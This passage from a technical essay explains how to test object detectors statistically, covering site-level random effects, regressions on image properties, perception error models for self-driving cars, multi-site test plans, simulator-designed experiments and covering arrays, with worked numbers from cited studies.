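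Suppose the coefficients for daytime runs are 5 and −1.2, as before, and $\sigma$ is 2. At 2 km, the detector finds 93 percent of tanks at a typical site. It finds 65 percent at a site one standard deviation worse and 99 percent at a site one standard deviation better. The average over all sites is about 84 percent, well below 93 percent, because the detection rate can rise by at most 7 percentage points at better sites but can fall much further at worse ones.

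Averaging over sites also flattens the curve. To a good approximation, it divides every coefficient by

$$\sqrt{1 + 0.346\,\sigma^2} = \sqrt{1 + 0.346 \times 4} \approx 1.54$$

The slope flattens by about 35 percent, from −1.2 to −0.78 per kilometer, because averaging steep curves that fall at different distances produces a gentler curve. For example, a site with $u_s = -2$ has the same steep curve as a typical site, but shifted 1.7 km closer to the camera.

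The flatter slope describes the average over many deserts, so it suits a buyer who will send hundreds of systems to different places. A crew in one desert needs the steeper slope, because performance there will fall faster with range than the averaged curve predicts. The crew also needs to know whether its desert is a good or a bad one, which it can't learn from either slope.

A test at a single site gives the steep curve for that site but no estimate of $\sigma$, because the fit can't separate $u_s$ from $\beta_0$. Adding a few sites still leaves $\sigma$ poorly estimated. With five sites and an estimated $\sigma$ of 2, the true value could be from about 1.2 to 5.7, even if the testers knew the curve at each site exactly. The model also assumes that a site shifts the curve without changing its slope, which would be wrong if, for example, scrub mattered more at long range.

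### Regressions on neural detectors

*Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) fitted this kind of regression to five neural models, using fixed-camera video in which the birds occupy a small part of each frame. For each model, it regressed the log odds of finding a bird on six measured properties of the image, four of which appear in the table. Each coefficient is the change in log odds when that property increases by one standard deviation.

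| Model | Birds found | Size | Brightness | Contrast | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, fine-tuned | 90.6% | 0.24 | −1.37 | −0.63 | −1.02 |
| RT-DETR, fine-tuned | 90.4% | −0.04 | −2.95 | −2.80 | −0.01 |
| Mask R-CNN, fine-tuned | 96.8% | 0.00 | −5.29 | −3.93 | −3.71 |
| YOLO-World, original | 31.6% | 0.64 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| SAM 3, original | 90.2% | 0.08 | −2.63 | −2.30 | −0.03 |

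In four of the five models, brightness and contrast had much larger coefficients than size. For RT-DETR, an increase of one standard deviation in brightness cut the odds of finding a bird to about a twentieth, while size made almost no difference. Yet when the researchers sorted the birds by size alone, RT-DETR found 83.5 percent of the smallest ones, 15 percentage points less than in its best size group. An analyst who tested only size would have attributed this difference to size, but in the joint regression other properties account for it.

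This may be partly because the regression includes a separate term for each video. A fixed camera films birds from a limited set of distances, so the video terms could absorb much of size's effect. These terms are ordinary coefficients rather than random effects, so they account for differences between the recorded sessions but can't predict how much a new session will differ. The researchers also warn that the properties are correlated and that Mask R-CNN made too few errors for its coefficients to be stable.

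A more flexible curve can correct errors from assuming the wrong shape, but not errors from leaving out a factor. *CODEI* (2025) models the miss rates of driving detectors with Gaussian process classification, which lets the data determine the shape of the curve. Its variables include object size and weather, but the paper does not claim that they cover every factor that matters.

*Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for the remaining scatter in a detector's scores, which vary noticeably between images at similar distances. The measure is the greatest distance at which the score still exceeds a threshold with a required probability. A buyer learns more from this than from the distance at which the average score crosses the threshold, but the measure still depends on the mix of images in the test.

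### Object difficulty as a distribution

Jia, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *C-MASS*, represent the hidden drivers as a single random quantity. They studied detectors that use lidar, for which the number of laser points on a car plays much the same role as pixels on target. In earlier work, the team had found that the miss rate falls roughly as a power of the number of points $N$:

$$P(\text{miss} \mid N) = N^{-\lambda}$$

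Jia and colleagues define an object's difficulty $D$ as the logarithm of the number of points the detector needs to find it. They say difficulty reflects influences such as an unusual shape or the way the object interacts with the background. The detector misses the object if $D$ is greater than $\log N$. If $D$ has an exponential distribution, the power law follows, because $P(D > \log N) = e^{-\lambda \log N} = N^{-\lambda}$.

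If all cars were equally difficult, the detector would miss every car below a certain number of points and find every car above it. The slope of the real curve therefore measures how much the hidden factors vary within one dataset.

The team fitted a version with a minimum difficulty $\mu$ to two datasets in which vehicles share their lidar data, one from real roads and one simulated. For a single viewpoint with $N$ lidar points on the car, the miss rate is $e^{-\lambda(\log N - \mu)}$ once $\log N$ exceeds $\mu$. The fit gave $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\mu = 3.9$ for the real roads, and $\lambda = 1.6$ and $\mu = 0.9$ for the simulation. If the logarithms are natural, the formula gives a miss rate for a car with 100 points of 23 percent on the real roads and 0.3 percent in the simulation.

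The number of points is the same in both cases, so it can't predict the miss rate unless we also know how difficulty is distributed in that place. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to noisier real data. The fitted curves follow only the overall trend, and the team used them to generate large simulations, not to predict results for particular cars.

### Perception error models for driving

Developers of self-driving cars use fitted detection curves to simulate traffic without simulating every camera image. A perception error model takes the true positions of surrounding objects and returns the flawed list that the car's software would probably have produced. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such models from 1,000 recorded 20-second scenes, which they ran through the open-source driving software Apollo.

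Their factors are the object's distance, its direction and how much of it is visible. They divided the area around the car into 10 m rings and 30-degree sectors, with four levels of visibility in each zone. Some cells contained few or no objects, so the team estimated performance in each cell partly from its neighbors. Like a response surface, this assumes that performance changes gradually with position.

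The model also accounts for persistence by making the chance of detecting an object in each cell depend on whether the software detected it in the previous frame. Suppose that chance is 95 percent after a hit and 20 percent after a miss. In the long run, the software detects the object in 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80 percent, of frames. After one miss, it has a 33 percent chance of missing the next five frames, which span 2.5 seconds at the data's two frames per second. If the frames were independent, with the same 80 percent detection rate, that chance would be 0.03 percent.

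Such gaps can matter more than the average. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) simulated traffic lights that respond to vehicles detected by automated cars, and compared random misses with realistic ones. The average number of detected vehicles was similar in both cases. But in the realistic version, a truck could hide the road behind it for a long time, and the controller underestimated the delay because that stretch looked empty. Random misses did less harm because they were brief and scattered.

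The model by Piazzoni and colleagues reproduces some of this persistence but not its cause. It gives every object in a cell the same chances of being detected, so it can't represent one oddly shaped vehicle that the software misses for as long as it is in view. The model also omits weather and false detections.

The team ran each model 500 times in a simulated street where a pedestrian steps in front of the car. With the camera-only model, the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs. It never came that close with lidar, alone or combined with the other sensors. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but estimated their position inaccurately, so the car failed to detect the danger. A response surface fitted only to detections and misses would have made the three sensor setups look about equally safe in this scenario.

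In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) ran a YOLOv5 detector that warns of other aircraft on 10,000 simulated images. They fitted a curve that predicts its probability of detection from the difference in altitude and the time until the aircraft would meet. They then used the curve to calculate in which situations a miss would be most dangerous, and retrained the detector with more attention to those situations.

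Retraining barely changed the share of aircraft the model found in a general test, from 38 to 39 percent, but it cut near collisions in 1,000 simulated encounters by 37 percent. Two factors were enough to guide the retraining, even though they left out most of what varied between images. Corso and colleagues treated the curve as an approximation and gave extra weight to the worst outcomes to allow for its errors. The retraining and the encounters both used the airspace around one California airport, so the result doesn't establish that the curve would work elsewhere.

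### A robot that relies on apparent size

*SAFARI* (Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues, 2026) reports field tests of a four-legged robot that searches an area for dangerous or unwanted objects. When its detector finds nothing, the robot has to decide whether the ground is clear or an object is too small to detect from that distance. It uses a formula based on apparent size, in which a view counts fully if an object of the assumed size would appear at least 40 pixels wide, partly between 40 and 18 pixels, and not at all below 18. For an object 40 cm across, these limits fall at 3.6 and 8.0 m.

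The measured detection rates only partly followed apparent size. The detector found trash cans in over 90 percent of frames out to 6 m, but rarely found bottles or number plates beyond 3.5 m. However, its rate reached 52 percent for bottles but never rose above 25 percent for number plates, even though the plates are larger, at 40 cm wide. The results for plates also differed between sunlight and shadow. Kafkasyali and colleagues name background, light and the detector's training data as possible reasons for the difference between plates and bottles, but their data can't separate these causes.

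The type of object is also confounded with the site, because the plates were on storage tanks at one site and the bottles were beside a road at another. Comparisons between sites have the same problem. The robot found about 80 percent of the objects at the road and the tanks, but only 50 percent at a collapsed building, where it was looking for people and bags instead. The researchers attribute the lower rate to low contrast with the rubble, but people and bags may also be harder for this detector to find at any site.

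An error in the size formula can make the robot stop searching too soon. When the researchers set the assumed object width to 40 cm, the robot found all eight objects beside the road. At 2.4 m, the robot accepted more distant views as proof that the ground was clear, finished 23 percent sooner and found four objects. Each result comes from one run, and the robot found between six and eight objects in four other runs at 40 cm, so the number of objects missed because of the larger width is uncertain.

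In both runs, the robot reported covering more than 99.9 percent of the accessible ground. That figure is the share of ground that was sufficiently observed according to the formula, so it can be close to 100 percent even when the detector has missed half the objects.

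## Test designs for conditions the factor list leaves out

The robot's coverage figure was misleading because its formula included apparent size but not contrast or clutter. A tester with a short factor list has the same problem, and can respond by visiting more places, measuring the recorded images, running experiments in a simulator or testing more combinations of conditions. Visiting more places can show that a condition missing from the list affects detection, but not which one. Measuring the images can identify a missing condition if somebody has a way to measure it. Simulators and combination tests examine the conditions already on the list more thoroughly.

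### Many places with few runs each

Suppose a detector finds 80 percent of tanks on average across all the deserts where an army might use it, and the rate varies between deserts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The between-site variance $\sigma_b^2$ is then 0.01. A single hit or miss has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which leaves a within-site variance $\sigma_w^2$ of 0.15. If a tester visits $S$ randomly chosen sites and makes $n$ runs at each, the variance of the measured average is

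$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{S\,n}$$

Adding runs at each site shrinks only the second term. The table compares four plans, with the cost of moving to a site set equal to the cost of 20 runs.

| Plan | Cost, in runs | Standard error | Typical 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sites, 100 runs each | 360 | 6.2 points | ±27 points |
| 3 sites, 1,000 runs each | 3,060 | 5.8 points | ±25 points |
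| 10 sites, 16 runs each | 360 | 4.4 points | ±10 points |
| 30 sites, 10 runs each | 900 | 2.9 points | ±6 points |

Spreading the same 300 runs over 30 sites instead of 3 cuts the margin by more than three quarters. The three-site margin is wide partly because the tester has to estimate the variation between deserts from only three results. Thirty sites cost more, but ten sites with 16 runs each cost the same as three with 100 each and cut the margin from 27 points to 10. The most economical number of runs per site is about $\sqrt{20 \times 0.15/0.01}$, or 17.

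*Internal replication as a tool for evaluating reproducibility in preclinical experiments* (2025) reanalyzes data from an animal experiment that tested a treatment at three sites. An ordinary analysis found a significant effect (p = 0.002), but the size of the effect differed between sites. When the analysis used this variation between sites as the noise, the effect was no longer significant, because the sample size then depended on the number of sites rather than the number of animals.

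Testing at more sites also makes it more likely that at least one is unusual. If one desert in ten has dense scrub, the chance that a random sample includes no such desert is 73 percent with three sites and 4 percent with 30.

The drawback is that the tester learns little about each site. Suppose that 3 of the 30 sites have scrub and a detection rate of 50 percent, while the other 27 have a rate of 80 percent. With ten runs per site, about two of the scrub sites and one of the ordinary sites will have five detections or fewer. A low score is therefore a reason to film more at that site and then compare the footage with footage from sites that scored higher.

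These calculations apply only if the sites are a fair sample. eXtension's *Analysis of Variance (ANOVA)* likewise requires the locations in crop trials to represent all possible locations. An army tests on land it owns or can borrow, and declaring "site" a random effect in the software doesn't make that land representative of the country where the army will fight.

Testers can treat days the same way as sites. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* recommends a random effect for day-to-day differences so that the results apply beyond the few days tested, though ten consecutive days in June can't represent conditions in December.

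### Measurements taken from the images

Testers can also measure properties of the recorded images and add them to the regression as covariates, which are variables they record but don't set. The bluebird regressions included brightness, contrast and clutter. A covariate can help analysts apply test results to another desert. If clutter explains many of the misses, a drone can photograph the new desert without any tanks, and the analyst can reweight the test results to match the clutter there.

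Covariates can also hide the effect of a factor. Suppose night harms detection only by lowering contrast. In a regression with both variables, the harm will appear in the coefficient for contrast, and the coefficient for time of day will be near zero. A careless reader could conclude that the detector works as well at night as by day. To estimate the total effect of night, the analyst has to leave contrast out of the regression. Because nobody sets the covariates, they can be confounded with each other, as visibility and background complexity were in the underwater photographs.

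A simple plot can suggest a covariate. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis et al., 2024) maps where in the frame a detector for drone video made its errors. Most of the missing or wrong detections were near the edges of the image. Position in the frame is easy to record, but a test plan based on terrain, weather and range would not include it.

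A person has to think of covariates such as brightness, clutter and position. An embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image, may capture several image properties at once. In February 2026, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* proposed an embedding that represents how degraded an image is, regardless of what it shows. The researchers attached a small network to a detector's internal signals. They trained it to produce similar embeddings for two different photographs put through the same sequence of degradations, such as blur followed by noise, and different embeddings for images degraded in different ways.

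If $z(x)$ is the description of image $x$ and $\mu$ is the average description of clean images, both scaled to length 1, the degradation score is

$$S(x) = 1 - z(x)^{\top}\mu$$

The score is 0 for an image whose description matches the clean average, and it rises as the two diverge. The researchers tested it on four detectors with computed corruptions. A degraded image scored higher than a clean one 84 to 89 percent of the time at the mildest severity, depending on the detector, and 96 to 97 percent of the time at the highest. The best measure based on a detector's own confidence or uncertainty reached 55 percent at the mildest severity, barely better than chance, and 78 percent at the highest.

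Real snow, rain and fog were harder to separate from normal weather, with results ranging from 64 to 97 percent. Adding computer-generated weather to the training images improved the results.

A tester could use this score to account for haze, blur or a dirty lens that nobody recorded. But the experiments measured how well it separates degraded images from clean ones and did not test whether it predicts misses. The researchers caution that a detector may work on a degraded image and may fail on a clean one because of the objects or their surroundings. The score is also designed not to depend on what an image shows, so a tank in scrub on a clear day should score about the same as one on bare soil. Hiding the vehicle or the ground, as in the radar experiments, is a better way to check whether a detector relies on the background.

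### Designed experiments in a simulator

In a simulator, a tester can move a tank from soil to scrub and leave everything else unchanged. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, builds a method on this kind of control. A program generates images with planned combinations of factor levels, and the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is, becomes the response. For each factor $j$, an analysis of variance then calculates

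$$F_j = \frac{\text{variation in loss between the levels of factor } j}{\text{variation in loss within the levels}}$$

with both quantities scaled so that a factor with no effect has a value of about 1. Sarkar looks for two kinds of fault. The network may do badly at levels that were rare or absent in training, or its loss may depend on a factor that should be irrelevant. The method then generates training images to correct the faults it has found.

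Sarkar tested this on dSprites, a collection of simple pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts, after planting two faults in a training set of 30,000 images. Squares always appeared on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the images included only 5 of the 40 possible orientations. The network classified every training image correctly but only 49.9 percent of a balanced test set. The table shows $F$ for each factor.

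| Factor | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 219.7 | 8.3 |
| Size | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Orientation | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Horizontal position | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The audit identified both planted faults, but it detected the one in horizontal position only weakly. Size had a higher value than horizontal position, and vertical position was also statistically significant, although Sarkar had planted no fault in either. By the method's own rule, both should count as shortcuts, but Sarkar doesn't list them.

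Horizontal position probably scored so low because the fault is an interaction between position and shape. On the left, the network tends to get squares right and hearts wrong, and on the right it does the opposite. The average loss is therefore similar across the picture, so an analysis of one factor at a time largely misses the fault. Sarkar acknowledges that strong interactions may require a larger design and an analysis of several factors together.

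In a small test design, an interaction between two factors could look like the effect of another factor. Sarkar describes a fractional factorial design with eight runs for the five factors, but used 5,000 balanced images for the actual audit. In the eight-run design, the code for the fourth factor is the product of the codes for the first two. If the factors follow the order of the table, the interaction between shape and horizontal position would be indistinguishable from an effect of size, and the tester would correct the wrong factor.

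The audit helped to explain the network's failure. Training on 3,000 extra images aimed at the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9 to 79.0 percent, but the same number of images drawn at random from the full range of factors raised it to between 82 and 85 percent.

Sarkar also tried penalizing the network whenever its internal description of an image changed with an irrelevant factor. On dSprites this lowered accuracy from 79.0 to 75.1 percent. In a second experiment, with a network that labeled every pixel of simple artificial scenes, $F$ fell from 89.8 to 9.8 for background complexity after correction with the penalty, but rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that a network prevented from using one cue may rely on others instead.

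After the correction, camera angle explained a large share of a very small error. The correction had raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 94.8 to 99.8 percent, and $F$ compares a factor's effect with the variation that remains, so the new values can be high even though little error is left. Still, a tester who rechecked only the background after such a correction would not notice the change.

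A simulator can confound two factors. In a third experiment, Sarkar made one drawing style enlarge the objects by 30 percent and another shrink them by 21 percent. With this flawed generator, $F$ for style was 7.1, up from 2.4 with a correct one, and $F$ for size was 3.6, down from 11.4. Detecting the flaw this way requires a correct generator for comparison, which a tester with only one desert simulator would lack.

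The method's main limit, as Sarkar states, is that it audits only the factors that the generator exposes. If a simulator has no setting for scrub, a tester can't use it to find out that scrub matters. The method is more useful once field results suggest that a condition matters, because a tester can then vary that condition alone.

Planners also have to divide their budget between cheap, crude simulations and more realistic, expensive tests. Engineers call a test's realism its fidelity. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose choosing one test at a time. If $p$ is the current probability that a system meets a requirement, the remaining uncertainty is

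$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$ is 1 when $p$ is 50 percent and 0 when the answer is certain. The method selects tests to reduce $H$ at low cost, and each result updates $p$. The team applied it to the detector YOLOv8 in a simulated roundabout, with requirements such as working in rain and with a quarter of the view blocked. Testing stopped when $H$ fell below 0.01, so $p$ was either above 99.9 percent or below 0.1 percent. The team reports a 41 percent cost saving.

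That certainty depends on how well the simulations represent the real environment. If none of them include scrub, $p$ can reach 99.9 percent for a detector that fails in scrub. In their other paper, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues say that methods for combining evidence of different fidelity still need to be adapted to AI.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of runs that includes every combination of levels for any $t$ factors. With $t = 2$, it includes every pair. Three factors with two levels each have eight cells, but four runs cover all 12 pairs:

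| Run | Time | Weather | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Soil |
| 2 | Day | Haze | Scrub |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Scrub |
| 4 | Night | Haze | Soil |

Run 2 will reveal a detector failure that occurs whenever haze and scrub are combined, but none of the four runs will reveal one that also requires night. According to *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025), the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so a planner can include many more factors than in a factorial design.

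The same count can describe an existing dataset. In an example from Lanus and Freeman, a dataset contains an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, each described by hair, live birth and habitat. The four animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values, or 83 percent. The two missing pairs are hair with egg-laying, and egg-laying with an ocean habitat.

Comparing the pairs of factor values in two datasets may help predict whether a system will lose accuracy in a new place. Lanus and Freeman describe a network that learned to recognize aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse in Northern California. A network trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy in the south. The northern images covered 10 percent more of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs. This example involves only two regions, but the comparison needs no test results from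 the new place.

Testers can also check which recorded conditions belong on the list. In another study that Lanus and Freeman describe, researchers repeatedly trained a network from scratch, leaving out one combination of conditions each time, and compared its results on images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, type of landscape and hour of the day affected both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct. Season affected only the share found, and the camera's maximum tilt affected neither. This method is a better basis for a factor list than a planner's intuition, but only a developer who can retrain the network many times can use it. Lanus and Freeman also note that the conditions that affect an AI system may not be known at the start.

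Wiesbrock's objection that coverage ignores frequency also applies to training data. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many faults in ordinary software appear every time the triggering combination occurs, so one test can find them. But a network learns from repeated examples, and one image of a combination may have no influence on it. In a pilot study with simpler machine learning models, they found that uneven frequencies could raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not always remove the effect. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) had already extended the coverage measures to count how often each combination occurs.

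A tester needs to repeat the runs in a covering array to estimate a miss rate. If a detector misses half the tanks in haze and scrub, a single run with that pair of conditions has an even chance of a hit, which the tester would record as a pass.

### Predicting combinations from simpler tests

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses tests of one or two image changes to predict the effect of three or four together. Suppose a tester can change an image's scale, contrast and blur, each at one of five strengths or not at all. Of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible tests, one has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

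If the changes act independently, a network's success rate under combined changes is the product of its success rates under each change alone. This was roughly true for most networks tested on rotated and rescaled objects. Real changes often interact, so TestifAI runs the 91 simpler tests and uses their results to train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the results of the other 125.

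Arif and colleagues checked the predictions against complete tests of five models, including the detector YOLOv11 on driving images. More than 90 percent of the predictions for individual tests were within 10 percentage points of the measured results, though this figure includes tests used to train the random forest. For a group of severe combinations absent from the training data, the largest error in the average was 10.9 points. The method needed 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs than complete testing.

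These results support the sparsity of effects, because single changes and pairs provided most of the information about larger combinations. However, an error of 11 points could still change whether a system passes. Adding some three-way tests improved the predictions, so it is a sensible precaution if a planner suspects a strong interaction. Arif and colleagues recommend the method for exploring a given family of changes, not for discovering new ones.

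An accurate average can also hide many vulnerable inputs. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) examined four models that answer questions about images. It applied five kinds of image degradation and five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths, to 1,500 questions. Each question therefore had 40 tests with one change and 400 that changed both the image and the text.

Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, passed all 40 single tests on 540 and 658 questions, respectively. They failed at least one of the 400 combinations on 29 and 26 percent of these questions, although they failed only about 0.5 and 0.4 percent of the combined tests. Among the questions on which they also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, they failed another combination on 14 and 11 percent.

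A question counts as affected if even one of 400 attempts fails, so these percentages are not ordinary error rates. Most of the failures were real, though. About 90 percent recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests, and reviewers upheld between 57 and 63 of 71 recorded failures, depending on how strictly they treated disputed answers.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. The table shows the percentage of affected questions that each found.

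| Choice of tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 44 |
| Covering array for pairs | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models | 80 | 80 |

Covering arrays beat random choice but did worse than testing the strongest changes first. They spread the tests evenly over all strengths, while the failures were concentrated in particular combinations. The learned order did best, and it needed no earlier combined tests of the model being tested. That could be useful for military systems, since the Department of Defense lists rapid configuration changes among the difficulties of testing AI. But the order requires complete results from other models, and nobody has shown that it works for detectors, which have no typed question to alter.

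The failures also clustered by question. Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one combined test on 29 percent of the questions. If every test had failed independently at the average rate of about 0.5 percent, that figure would have been 87 percent. Some questions or images were therefore much more fragile than others under the same list of changes. Wan and Wang's factors don't explain why, but a tester could look for a reason by comparing the images that failed repeatedly with those that never failed.
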